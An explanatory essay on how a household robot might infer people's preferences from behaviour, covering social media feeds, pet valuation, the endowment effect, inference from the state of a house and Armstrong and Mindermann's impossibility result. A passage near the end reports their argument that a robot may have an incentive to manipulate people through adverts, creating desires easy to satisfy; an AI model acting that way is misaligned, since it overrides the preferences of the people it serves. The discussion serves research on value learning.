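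Asking people what they prefer can change their answer. Kanwal and Tran review decades of experiments in which people's preferences depended on the wording or order of the questions. In one classic case, people favoured a medical treatment when told how many patients survive but not when told how many die, although the numbers were equivalent. People also tend to value an option more once they have chosen it, particularly if their initial preference was weak. So when someone reports a preference after a careful conversation with a robot, the conversation may have produced it.

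### Is there a consistent chooser underneath?

These rules are easiest to defend if people have stable preferences that hunger, distraction and bad information obscure. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object that much of behavioural economics assumes this. Economists who make this assumption picture a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, and try to work out what that agent would choose without the shell's interference. Infante et al. argue that psychology gives no reason to believe in such an agent.

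Their main example is a cafeteria where customers tend to take whatever is at the front of the counter. Suppose a customer takes cake when the cake is at the front, and fruit when the fruit is. It's hard to say what mistake this customer is making, though an economist might say that one of the two choices must be a mistake. The customer might know everything about both foods, reason perfectly and have complete self-control, and still find the cake more tempting from close up. So even without any error of reasoning, there may be no single answer to whether this person prefers cake or fruit.

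The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied in *On the Econ within* (2016) that correcting preferences for mistakes doesn't require assuming an inner agent who chooses flawlessly. An economist can ask what would be better for someone, given what they care about, without that assumption. Bernheim and Rangel's rule doesn't require it either, since it ranks options by people's actual choices and leaves some pairs unranked.

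These replies defend the cautious rule better than they defend the ambitious calculations. The soda estimate gives a specific quantity that each household would buy if it were better informed and had more self-control. If Infante and colleagues are right, a range of quantities may suit the household equally well, depending on where the shop puts the soda. This objection weakens the nutrition-knowledge part of the estimate less than the self-control part, because a household can at least be wrong about nutritional facts.

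Sugden's own answer is to give people more opportunities to get what they may turn out to want, rather than try to satisfy inferred preferences. A robot could easily do this with snacks by keeping both apples and chocolate in the cupboard. The approach is less helpful when the robot has to make an irreversible choice for someone.

### Trying the rules on social media feeds

Social media companies have inferred preferences from behaviour for years. An engagement-based feed predicts which posts someone will reply to, repost or linger over, and shows them more posts like those. Unlike a kitchen robot, these feeds have millions of users, so researchers can ask people whether the inferences were right.

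Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) surveyed 806 Twitter users for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person and the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed. The researchers mixed the two sets and asked about each tweet, including whether the person wanted to see tweets like it.

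Users rated the algorithm's tweets only slightly higher overall than those in the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations. They rated its political tweets lower than the chronological feed's political tweets, by 0.18. The algorithm's tweets were also angrier (by 0.47) and more hostile to the other political side (by 0.24). Twitter's internal experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site, so behaviour and stated preference conflict here, at least for politics.

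The chronological feed reflects a choice made in advance, since people decide whom to follow before they know what will turn up. On political tweets, then, what people choose in advance agrees with what they say on reflection, and both conflict with what they engage with. That agreement is some reason to trust them, but it isn't fully independent evidence because, as Milli and colleagues point out, people tend to follow accounts that the algorithm has already shown them.

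The researchers then built a third feed from the same tweets, using the ten that each person most wanted to see. These tweets were less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, but almost all of the improvement came from removing tweets by the other political side and tweets attacking the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Even when asked what they want to see, people apparently don't mind abuse aimed at their opponents. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell a lot without the feed showing more tweets from the reader's own side, but this version relied on the researchers' judgement as well as the users'.

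This part of the study was exploratory. There were only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, and the engagement algorithm had picked half of them. Users might welcome civil posts from the other side if more were available.

A later study of the same site, by then renamed X, may help explain why engagement misleads. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026), Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues surveyed 715 users about 19 basic values, from humility to hedonism, and compared their answers with the posts in their feeds. According to Stanford's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage* (2026), posts that clashed with a user's values were more likely to reach the algorithmic feed than posts that matched them, because users are more likely to engage with things they disagree with. 404 Media reports that replies made up only 6.8 per cent of interactions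 but had a disproportionate effect on what the algorithm showed next.

Part of this apparent conflict between two preferences comes from a mistake about the choice set. By the time someone writes an angry reply, the post is already on their screen, so they are choosing only between answering it and scrolling past. The algorithm treats the reply as if they had chosen that post over all the others they could have seen. Fixing this requires a better account of what the person was choosing between, not a rule for weighing conflicting choices.

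Where a real conflict remains, one remedy is to let users set the weights themselves. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) let people choose how much each value should count, and the system scored posts by the values they expressed. In experiments with 141 and 250 people, users built feeds that reflected the values they wanted and differed substantially from their engagement-based feeds. In Stanford's account of his study, Epstein warned that a similar tool from his team could echo people's own tastes back to them. The results for the third Twitter feed suggest that his concern is justified.

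People may express different preferences when they choose on someone else's behalf. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, interviewed 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 who said they wanted high-quality news but engaged with low-quality posts. The participants put together a feed for an imaginary person and found it more satisfying than an engagement-maximising feed. Their feed also used more reliable sources, though they tried to include things the imaginary person would enjoy as well. The study excluded people who showed no gap between what they said and did, so it can't show how common the gap is. It also can't show whether participants would read such a feed if it were their own.

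Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026) come closer to testing that in *Compass*. They distinguish stated preferences, which people can give on demand, from *reflective* preferences, which people work out over time by considering their goals and how they want to spend their attention. Their browser extension for YouTube Shorts prompts this reflection while people are watching. For example, if someone watches several video game clips and then dislikes one, it may ask whether they want to avoid such clips in future. The extension then removes and inserts videos directly, and simulates viewing behaviour to steer YouTube's algorithm.

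In a ten-day trial with fifteen people, some used the full system and the rest used a version that left them to set their preferences and update the feed on their own initiative. Users of the full system wanted to see 49.3 per cent of the videos in their feeds, compared with 20.3 per cent in the other group. They revised their preferences 11.5 times on average, while the other group hardly ever did.

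How people spent their time is more telling. Users of the full system spent 58.7 per cent of their viewing time on videos they wanted to see, which was more than those videos' share of the feed. In the other group, such videos made up 21.0 per cent of viewing time and 20.3 per cent of the feed. So when the feed offered more of what people said they wanted, they watched it, and at least part of the gap between what they said and what they watched came from what was on offer. With 15 people, this is only suggestive. The system had also helped its users form the preferences that the researchers used to judge it.

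That last problem would be much larger for a feed that someone had used for years. YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm* reports that Americans prefer chronological feeds to algorithmic ones by 46 to 26 per cent, but that the heaviest users prefer algorithmic feeds by 44 to 38. People who like algorithmic feeds may use social media more, or heavy use may teach people to like them. In the second case, a learner that asked heavy users what they wanted would partly be measuring the feed's effect on them.

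## Estimating attachment when people refuse to trade

People choose snacks and posts several times a day, which gives a learner plenty of choices to reconcile, but hardly anyone ever chooses whether to give up the family cat. Things with sentimental value often leave no record of choices. No shop sells a substitute for the father's cup, nobody has offered to buy it, and it may have sat in the cupboard for years without anyone deciding to keep it. A record of dinners doesn't help with the cat either, because it is consistent with any weight on attachment. The family's spending on the cat, such as vet's bills, is more informative.

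### What a vet's bill can show

Suppose a unit of nutrition is worth 1 to a family. To keep the numbers simple, count the whole cat as one unit of attachment instead of 10, so that the size of $w_s$ is the amount of food the cat is worth to them. The cat falls dangerously ill five times. Each time the treatment costs as much as 40 units of food, and each time the family pays. With β set to 1, the softmax rule gives this record a probability of

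$$P(\text{pays five times out of five}) = \left(\frac{1}{1+e^{-(|w_s|-40)}}\right)^5$$

| Size of the weight on attachment | Probability of the record |
|---|---|
| 38 | about 1 in 42,000 |
| 40 | 3% |
| 42 | 53% |
| 45 | 97% |
| 50 | 99.98% |
| 400 | almost exactly 100% |

The likelihood climbs steeply until the weight passes about 40, and after that it is almost flat. The five payments are good evidence that the cat is worth at least 40 units of food, but weights of 50 and 400 explain them equally well. A program that looks for the best-fitting weight would keep raising it forever. If the program starts from a range of equally likely weights, the top of the range determines the answer. Its average estimate is about 71 if the range stops at 100, and about 521 if it stops at 1,000.

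To get an upper bound, the robot has to see the family turn a bill down. Hrynowski and Lall's *52% of U.S. Pet Owners Skipped or Declined Veterinary Care* describes a Gallup survey of 2,498 American dog and cat owners, in which 37 per cent had declined some recommended care in the past year and another 15 per cent had stayed away from the vet because of barriers such as money. PetSmart Charities' *52% of U.S. Pet Owners Have Skipped or Declined Recommended Veterinary Care* reports that 71 per cent of these owners named cost as the key factor, which includes both people who couldn't afford the care and people who didn't think it was worth the money. Only the second group reveals a limit to its attachment, because the first couldn't have paid. dvm360's *Many pet owners cannot afford veterinary care, survey finds* reports that 64 per cent of owners in the same survey said a payment plan would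 let them spend at least twice as much on life-saving treatment, so a robot that ignored what owners can afford could underestimate their attachment by half.

The payments may also have little to do with attachment. The family might feel that anyone who takes in an animal owes it treatment, or the law might require them to look after it. Duty and attachment would both lead the family to pay every time, so the robot can learn at most their sum from the record. If the family also paid 15 units to treat an injured stray that they did not want to keep, the robot could attribute roughly that much to duty.

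### Buying prices and selling prices

Offers to buy the thing could in principle produce both bounds, since a family that refuses $1,000 and accepts $2,000 values it somewhere between the two. But people's prices depend on whether they are buying or selling, even for objects they have had no time to grow fond of.

Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990), in *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem*, gave every other student in a class of 44 a Cornell mug that sold for $6 in the campus bookstore. Owners and non-owners could then trade. Because seating decided who got a mug, about half of the 22 mugs should have changed hands, but students made only 4, 1, 2 and 2 trades in the four rounds. The median owner wanted $5.25, while the median non-owner would pay no more than $2.25 to $2.75. The same students had just traded tokens with a fixed cash value almost exactly as economic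 theory predicts, so they evidently understood the procedure.

A later experiment with 77 students added a group of "choosers", who said at each price whether they would rather have a mug or the money. Choosers and owners had the same options, since both would go home with either a mug or cash, but the median value of a mug was $7.12 for owners, $3.12 for choosers and $2.87 for buyers. A robot that fitted weights to these answers would give a mug more than twice the weight if the person had received it a few minutes earlier. Kahneman and colleagues point out that sentimental attachment can't explain such an instant effect. They expect the effect wherever people own something for their own use that is hard to replace, such as a work of art, and a pet seems to qualify.

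A robot that takes away a cherished object puts the family in the owner's position, so the selling price seems the right one to use, provided it reflects how much the loss would matter to them. Kahneman and colleagues believed it did, because people give losses more weight than equal gains. Others suspected that the experimental method produced the gap between buying and selling prices. Plott and Zeiler (2005), in *The Willingness to Pay/Willingness to Accept Gap, the "Endowment Effect," Subject Misconceptions*, trained people thoroughly in the pricing procedure and found no significant gap for mugs. Isoni, Loomes and Sugden, in a reassessment with the same title, confirmed this for mugs but found that the gap persisted for lottery tickets. Fehr, Hakimov and Kübler (2015), in *The willingness to pay–willingness to accept gap*, could not reproduce the mug result. They found a gap even among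 people who had made no obvious errors in the practice rounds.

Owners may also be thinking about shop prices. In *The Endowment Effect and Beliefs About the Market*, Achtypi, Ashby and colleagues (2020) gave some volunteers a water bottle that sold for £6.99. The median owner wanted £4 for it and the median buyer offered £1, although the two groups had similar beliefs about what such bottles cost. In another experiment, owners asked for about what they thought the item should cost given its quality, while buyers wanted a bargain. The paper also cites a study by Weaver and Frederick in which a box of candy was priced at either $1.49 or $4.00. The higher price tag raised the average selling price from $1.58 to $2.88, but the average buying price only from $1.20 to $1.54. If this explanation is right, the selling price of an ordinary object is mostly an estimate of its market price. Selling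 prices would then be useless for measuring attachment to a shelter cat, which has a low market price however much the family loves it.

Chapman, Dean and colleagues (2023), in *Willingness to Accept, Willingness to Pay, and Loss Aversion*, surveyed 4,000 American adults about lottery tickets. The gap between people's selling and buying prices had little to do with how much they disliked losses in gambles, and a person's selling price barely predicted their buying price. One theory that fits these results is that people are cautious when unsure what something is worth to them. They won't sell for less than the top of the range they have in mind, or pay more than the bottom. People would then be stating both prices honestly, and the robot should store a range instead of looking for one true value between them. Lottery tickets are very different from heirlooms, though, and a German study that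 Chapman and colleagues cite did find a link between loss aversion and the gap for a physical object. Economists are still debating the question in papers such as *Reference Dependence and the Structure of the WTA/WTP Gap* (2026).

### Pricing a dog without selling it

In *Monetizing Bowser*, Carlson, Haeder and colleagues (2019) estimated what dogs are worth to their owners without asking anyone to give one up. They surveyed 4,682 American owners about a hypothetical strain of canine flu that gave their dog a 12 per cent chance of dying within a year. In the basic version, a vaccine cut the risk to 2 per cent. Each owner saw one price, drawn at random between $5 and $3,000, and said whether they would pay it. The answers implied that owners would pay $676 on average to reduce the risk by 10 percentage points, which values a dog's life at about $6,760. Carlson and colleagues thought this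 was probably too low and recommended $10,000, which they called "a very round number."

The estimate depends heavily on how Carlson and colleagues asked the question and what they assumed. Other owners considered a weaker vaccine that cut the risk to 6 per cent. They would pay $603 for it, which implies a value of $10,050. If a dog had a single value to its owner, removing 6 points of risk should have been worth about $406, or 60 per cent of $676. Carlson and colleagues also counted a "yes" only if the owner rated their certainty at 8 or more out of 10, and without that rule the value nearly doubles.

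The problem with the vet's bill also arises here. About 14 per cent of owners who saw a price between $2,500 and $3,000 said yes, so the survey didn't reveal their limit. Carlson and colleagues had to assume one, and they chose $15,000 for the vaccine. Assuming a higher limit raises the estimated value of the dog. In another study they cite, 10 out of 190 people claimed they would pay more than $100,000 for surgery to save a dog, so some owners may have no limit in this range.

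Carlson and colleagues also warn that people may spend less on reducing a risk than on saving an animal that is already ill. Cooking the cat would mean certain death for one particular animal, so a value based on small risks is probably too low for the robot's decision. But even $6,760 is far more than a family dinner costs, so these doubts don't justify cooking the pet.

Willingness to pay depends on more than wealth. Carlson and colleagues detected no effect of income, which they admit raises some concern about whether owners treated the question as a real purchase. Vetmeduni, a veterinary university in Vienna, describes a survey of dog and cat owners that also found that the emotional bond, not income, decided what owners would spend on life-saving treatment. But 6.5 per cent of dog owners and nearly 10 per cent of cat owners would have the animal put down in an emergency and spend nothing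 on treatment.

### Questions that people find offensive

Dog owners will answer a question about a vaccine, but if a robot asked how many dinners they would accept in exchange for the dog, they might well get angry instead of giving a number. In *Taboo Trade-offs*, Fiske and Tetlock observe that people asked to put a price on their children or friendships find the question itself morally offensive.

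In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) measured this reaction. Student political activists judged routine purchases, such as paying a cleaner, and taboo trades in things like votes, body organs and the right to adopt orphans. On a combined scale of outrage from 1 to 7, the routine purchases averaged 2.7 and the taboo trades 4.5. Libertarians, unlike the other activists, hardly minded the taboo trades.

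In a second experiment, 228 people read about a hospital director. In half the versions, he could spend $1 million on a liver transplant for a five-year-old called Johnny or on equipment and salaries. Readers were least outraged when he quickly chose to save Johnny (1.5) and most outraged when he thought for a long time and chose the equipment and salaries (5.7). Even when he saved Johnny, thinking for a long time first raised outrage to about 3.4. In the other versions, he had to choose between two sick children, and readers preferred him to take his time. Tetlock and colleagues explain the difference by saying that "to compare is to destroy," because weighing a life against money breaks a commitment to treat life as beyond price.

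A household robot could therefore offend a family by asking how many dinners their cat is worth, and perhaps also by visibly calculating it, even if the answer is correct. The evidence is indirect, since none of these trades involved pets. People buy and sell pets openly, so the taboo may apply much more strongly to eating a pet than to selling one.

### A large weight, a rule or a different kind of value

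A family that turns down every offer for its cat may just give the cat a very large weight. If so, a big enough offer would succeed, and a weighted sum is the right model but the cat's weight is unknown. Everyday risks can help estimate it, much as they did in the dog survey. Suppose the family opens a window on hot days, knowing that this gives the cat one chance in 10,000 of a fatal fall. If the fresh air is worth 1 unit of food to them, the cat is probably worth less than about 10,000 units. A robot that assumed a weight of a million to be safe would count the risk as an expected loss of 100 units and keep the window shut.

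Perhaps the family follows a rule against eating pets. A rule rejects the option before any weighing begins, so the refusal contains no information about $w_s$, and a robot that fits a weight to it will make bad predictions elsewhere. For example, the owners who would spend nothing on emergency treatment would let the animal die to save money, but presumably few of them would cook it. Since the pet dies in both cases, a sum that counts only nutrition, money and attachment to what is lost can't easily explain both decisions. The robot needs either a separate constraint or a feature for how the animal dies. It could look for a rule by considering an animal the family has little attachment to, such as a stray. If they would refuse just as firmly to eat it, attachment isn't the reason.

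An infinite weight is a poor substitute for a rule because it gives a score of minus infinity to any action with the slightest chance of killing the cat, including opening the window and driving to the vet. The robot then cannot rank those actions.

Tetlock and colleagues' account suggests that the cat may have a different kind of value from food, so any exchange rate between them is a mistake. A robot could represent this by comparing outcomes on attachment first and using nutrition only to break ties. But almost every action slightly changes the risk to the cat, so ties would be rare and nutrition would almost never count, and few families live that way. Tetlock and colleagues also note that people's choices may contradict their claims to give something infinite weight. Tetlock (2003), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, adds that people often accept a taboo trade-off once somebody redescribes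 it as routine or as a tragic choice between two sacred values.

That evidence makes an infinite value unlikely for most people. A large but finite weight, together with a rule against certain acts, fits better. Under any of the models, the robot would spare the cat when cooking an ordinary dinner. The models differ on the open window and on a famine in which the family would otherwise starve.

### What the state of the house shows

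A robot that has just arrived in a home hasn't seen anyone make a choice, but it can look around. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, argue that people have already arranged the place to suit themselves. In their example, Alice tells a robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention a vase in the way. She has been walking around the room for some time and the vase is still intact, so she has probably been taking care not to break it.

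Suppose, using invented numbers, that walking straight through the vase would save Alice 1 unit of effort, and that she has made five trips. If she didn't care about the vase, the softmax rule would give her a 27 per cent chance of going round it each time, and the vase would survive all five trips about once in 700 tries. If breaking it were as bad for her as 5 units of effort, it would survive all five 91 per cent of the time. The intact vase is therefore evidence, by about 650 to 1, that she cares this much rather than not at all. But the vase would be almost as likely to survive at 5 units as at 50, so this too gives only a lower bound on how much she cares.

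A healthy indoor cat is stronger evidence of attachment than a vase, because somebody must have fed the cat hundreds of times to keep it alive.

Shah and colleagues' method considers every past that could have led to the state the robot finds, $s_0$:

$$P(s_0 \mid w) = \sum_{\text{pasts ending in } s_0} P(\text{past} \mid w)$$

For a given set of weights $w$, a program works out what a person following the softmax rule might have done before the robot arrived, and adds up the probabilities of all the histories that end in $s_0$. It then adjusts the weights to make that total larger. Finally, it combines the inferred reward with the one the robot was given. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* treats $s_0$ as another kind of choice, in which the options are all the states people could have left the house in.

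The researchers tested the method in small simulated grids against three alternatives. One followed only the stated instructions, another penalised any change to the measured features, and a third penalised actions that made other states harder to reach.

| Test | Instructions alone | Penalty for any change | Penalty for closing off states | Inference from the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid a vase on the way to the door | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
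| Avoid a moving toy train as well | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Pick apples without being told to | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Keep the train powered, when told to | Succeeds | Partly | Partly | Succeeds |
| Keep the train powered, when not told to | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Avoid a vase that was never in Alice's way | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

The robot penalized for any change broke the train immediately, since a broken train stays where it is. Inference from the state did better because it could distinguish changes that Alice had avoided from changes she didn't mind. In the apple test, the robot found two apples in a basket that had started empty, concluded that Alice wanted apples there, and picked more.

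Some of the inferred weights were wrong even where the robot behaved well. In the train test, one of two batteries was gone and the train was running. The method partly inferred that Alice disliked having batteries, because that explained the scene almost as well as her wanting the train to run.

The failure in the last row matters most for sentimental value. Alice's route had never gone near that vase, so its survival was no evidence that she cared about it, and the robot walked straight through it. When the researchers gave the method less information about where Alice had started, the method included routes on which she could have broken the vase, and the robot avoided it. The survival of a family's most cherished possessions may well be equally uninformative. Letters in a box in the attic need no upkeep and are in nobody's way, so they survive whether the family treasures them or has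 forgotten them.

The method also has to assume how long people have been acting. If the assumed time is too long, the robot still learns what to avoid, because a vase that has survived longer is better evidence of care. But it gets worse at learning what to do, because it infers that someone who collected only two apples in all that time can't have wanted them much. If the assumed time is too short, the robot remains uncertain about everything.

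The experiments took place in tiny worlds where the researchers supplied the features and the robot knew exactly what every action would lead to. A real robot would need to know that cats, unlike vases, starve without food. It would also tend to leave everything as it is, because the method assumes that people already have the house the way they like it. This would be a problem when the family asks it to clear out the garage. The robot can't tell from the state of a house why people kept it that way, so it couldn't distinguish a family that is attached to its cat from one that keeps it to catch mice.

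Even Russell's robot has some evidence of this kind when it opens the empty fridge. If the food ran out an hour ago and the parents are at the shop, the fact that the cat is still alive is little evidence of how much the family values it compared with dinner. If the fridge has been empty for two days and there is fresh food in the cat's bowl, the family has been feeding the cat while short of food itself.

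## Why behaviour alone cannot separate values from mistakes, and what a wrong model costs

Every estimate so far has depended on an assumption about how people turn values into actions, such as the softmax rule or Evans and colleagues' hyperbolic discounter. Researchers chose these assumptions by hand and could have chosen badly. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that the robot can't avoid such assumptions by learning both what people value and how they make mistakes from behaviour alone, even if it prefers simple explanations.

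### Any reward fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a reward function $R$ plus a planner $p$. The planner turns the reward function into a policy $\pi$, which specifies what the person does in every possible situation:

$$p(R) = \pi$$

The robot knows π and has to work back to both $p$ and $R$.

Suppose a family never cook their cat, however hungry they get. They presumably value the cat and plan well, but they might hate the cat and always do the opposite of what they want, or they might want nothing and leave the cat alone out of habit. All three explanations predict the same behaviour, so watching the family for longer won't show which is right. Yet the robot should protect the cat if the family value it and cook it if they hate it, while if they want nothing, it doesn't matter what the robot does.

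For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour when given that reward function. One such planner ignores the reward function and always produces the observed behaviour. So even perfect knowledge of what a person would do doesn't rule out any reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann treat this as an instance of David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without extra assumptions.

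Observing the person in a second environment can resolve the ambiguity when the learner knows the planner, but it doesn't help here. The woman who walks to the shop for dinner mostly stays in once the shop shuts. If she plans well, she dislikes the walk and wants the dinner. Her behaviour fits equally well if she enjoys the walk, loathes the dinner and tends to pick whatever she likes least. She then goes while the shop is open because the trip ends in a dinner she loathes, and stays in once it shuts because the trip would just be a pleasant walk.

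A robot in this position can't guarantee much. Its *regret* is the difference between the value it achieves and the most it could have achieved. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which holds for any policy π the robot might follow:

$$\max_{R} \text{Reg}(\pi, R) \;\geq\; \tfrac{1}{2} \max_{\pi',\, R} \text{Reg}(\pi', R)$$

Whatever the robot does, some reward function that fits the family's behaviour gives it at least half the maximum possible regret. For example, suppose the robot can only cook the cat or spare it, and each option could be worth anything from −1 to 1, so the maximum regret is 2. A robot that always spares the cat risks a regret of 2, because the family might value cooking it at 1 and sparing it at −1. A robot that tosses a coin risks only 1. No policy has a better worst case, and tossing a coin requires no knowledge of the family, so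 by this standard the robot has learned nothing from watching them.

### Why preferring simple explanations doesn't help

The explanation that a family always does the opposite of what it wants seems contrived, and scientists routinely reject contrived explanations in favour of simpler ones that fit the same data. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore ask whether preferring simpler explanations would lead the robot to the right one. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes it out.

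They begin with three explanations that fit any behaviour whatever, which they call degenerate:

| Planner | Reward function | What this means for the family |
|---|---|---|
| Always produces the observed behaviour | 0 for everything | It wants nothing and acts by habit |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the family does, 0 for anything else | It wants to do exactly what it does |
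| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the family does, 0 for anything else | It hates everything it does |

Running the planner on the reward function produces the behaviour, so no explanation that fits can be much shorter than the shortest program for that behaviour. Each explanation in the table is that program plus a few extra lines, so all three are about as simple as a fitting explanation can be.

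If we reverse the sign of every reward in the sensible explanation, and change the planner to treat each reward as its opposite, the two changes cancel out and the predicted behaviour stays the same. The changes barely lengthen the program, so we can't use simplicity to tell a family that loves its cat from one that hates it.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the sensible explanation is more complex than the degenerate ones, because it has to specify how far each choice was a mistake. In one experiment they cite, thinking about the last digits of their social security number changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of these people's values would need a figure for the error in each case, which their behaviour alone doesn't supply. This claim about complexity is a conjecture, based on evidence that people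 from different cultures explain the same behaviour differently, that arguments change some people's minds about what is rational, and that nobody has found a simple formula despite centuries of trying. Even if the conjecture is false, simplicity can't help us determine whether someone loves the cat or hates it.

### Testing the argument

A program's length depends on the language it is written in. Someone could design a language in which the single character "0" stands for the sensible explanation and every other explanation takes pages. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by considering only those that can briefly express a few basic operations, such as reversing a sign or finding the highest number. They acknowledge that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable. But this doesn't help the robot much, because anyone designing a language to favour the right explanation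 would already have to know it.

A stronger objection is that small differences in length can matter a lot. In the usual formal version of Occam's razor, each extra bit in the program halves an explanation's starting probability, so 10 extra bits make it about a thousand times less likely. If the explanation in which the family hates its cat always needed 10 more bits than the one in which they love it, the robot could safely assume they love it. But we have no reason to expect the wrong explanation to be longer, because a program that looks for the highest score is about as long as one that looks for the lowest.

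Other measures of simplicity don't obviously do better. Counting the program's running time doesn't rule out the habit explanation, because it runs as fast as the behaviour itself. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be equally complex would exclude all three explanations in the table, but the robot could then combine two of them, attributing some of the family's actions to habit and the rest to wanting to do exactly those things.

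The theorem also assumes that the robot has complete evidence of the family's behaviour and no other evidence. Speaking is an action, so the family's policy already includes everything it would say if asked. A family that always did the opposite of what it wanted would also give misleading answers, so asking questions doesn't solve the problem without an assumption about honesty.

Looking inside a person's head might help separate their values from their mistakes. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, a poker player has a full house, and her opponent can beat her only if he has four tens, though he has been playing as if he does. She calls instead of folding. She may want the money and have judged from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and have judged from his confidence that he will win. She makes the same call in both cases, but someone who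 could read the calculation behind it might be able to tell what she wanted. They would first have to know which part of the calculation represented her chance of winning, and that is hard to work out in a human brain.

Armstrong and Mindermann have no formal definition of the "reasonable" explanation they want the robot to find. They mean one that agrees with human judgements about rationality, and they point out that a formal definition would probably solve the problem. There may also be more than one reasonable explanation, as there could be for the cafeteria customer who takes whatever is at the front of the counter.

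### What somebody has to assume

The robot therefore needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call a *normative assumption*, a judgement about what counts as a mistake and what counts as a value. Observation alone can't supply this judgement. People evidently make such assumptions all the time. When a friend locks himself out, we judge that he didn't want to spend the night on the doorstep, and other people agree. The theorem applies to us as much as to robots, so we must share assumptions that we didn't get just from watching each other.

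All the methods in the previous sections make at least one assumption about how people's choices relate to their values. The softmax rule assumes that people are more likely to choose what they value more, which excludes a family that always does the opposite of what it wants. Evans and colleagues assume that Alice's undiscounted values are her real ones. These methods can therefore still be useful despite the impossibility result, but their users can't expect more data to justify the assumptions.

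Shared judgement is a good source of assumptions where people agree. Nearly everyone would call salt in the coffee a mistake, and would accept that a family that never eats its cat is attached to it, or at least objects to eating it. People disagree much more about whether an afternoon chocolate bar is a lapse. A designer who gives the robot an assumption that settles this case is taking a side.

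The same difficulty arises when the robot influences the person. Suppose it shows someone manipulative adverts and they buy the product. The purchase could mean that they have come to like the product or that the robot has overridden their preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the robot may have an incentive to manipulate even if it thinks the first explanation is very unlikely. It can choose which desire to create, and might pick one so easy to satisfy that a small chance that the desire is genuine outweighs the likely harm.

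### Learning people's mistakes from data

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, asked how little a learner could assume. They replaced the hand-written planner with a neural network that takes a map and a set of rewards and predicts what the person will do. The network can represent many kinds of mistake and learns from behaviour which ones the person makes.

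They first assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar environments. This isn't enough, because someone who always did the opposite of what they wanted could do so everywhere. Shah and colleagues therefore added one of two further assumptions:

- **The learner knows what the person wants in some tasks.** It learns the planner from those tasks and then uses it to infer rewards in the others.
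- **The person plans nearly perfectly.** The learner trains the network to imitate a perfect planner, then adjusts the planner and the rewards together until they fit the person's behaviour.

The researchers tested both approaches on twelve kinds of simulated people moving around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. One kind planned perfectly, two discounted hyperbolically (one naive and one sophisticated), one was short-sighted, one was overconfident about where its moves would lead, and one was underconfident. The other six matched these but also made random slips. To score each method, the researchers calculated what share of the maximum reward a perfect planner would earn by pursuing the inferred rewards.

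| What the learner assumed | Average score, all twelve | Score for the perfect planner |
|---|---|---|
| It knows the rewards in 7,000 of 8,000 tasks | 89.5% | 86.9% |
| People plan nearly perfectly, and the network adjusts | 86.4% | 88.5% |
| People follow the softmax rule (network doesn't adjust) | 79.7% | 73.9% |
| People plan perfectly (network doesn't adjust) | 67.0% | 87.3% |
| People plan perfectly (exact calculation, no network) | 71.9% | 98.1% |
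| People plan the same way throughout, and nothing more | 2.6% | 2.6% |

The bottom row shows Armstrong and Mindermann's result in practice. Without an assumption about what people want or how well they plan, the learner inferred values that were almost useless. Yet with the walls moved and the rewards unchanged, it correctly predicted 72.4 per cent of the perfect planner's actions, compared with 63.6 per cent for the learner that started from near-perfect planning. Judging the learners by these predictions would have favoured the worse values, even though predicting behaviour in a new environment is usually a good test.

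Shah and colleagues concluded that learning the planner helps, but that the inaccuracy of current networks outweighs the benefit. Their evidence is the gap between 98.1 per cent for the exact calculation and about 87 per cent for the networks. Both scores are for the perfect planner, for whom the exact calculation's assumption is true. Across all twelve kinds of people, the networks that learned the planner did better than the exact calculation, which scored only 8.7 per cent for two of those who made random slips. Learning the planner therefore seems worthwhile when nobody knows what mistakes a person makes.

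Such a learner would be harder to use in a home, because the one that did best was given the rewards in seven eighths of its tasks. A robot could get such data from board games, where the players want to win, but a father's mistakes at chess may reveal little about his mistakes with food. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that people probably have different biases in different tasks. They also tested no real people, because they needed to know the true rewards to score the results.

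### How much a slightly wrong model can cost

No planner, learned or hand-written, will match a real person exactly, so it matters how quickly small errors in the planner turn into large errors in the inferred values. Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate, computer scientists at Oxford, have studied this in a series of papers. They suppose that a person with the true reward function $R^*$ behaves according to a model $g$, while the learner believes in a different model $f$. With unlimited data, the learner settles on some reward function $R_h$ that explains the behaviour under its own model:

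$$f(R_h) = g(R^*)$$

The question is then how far $R_h$ can be from $R^*$.

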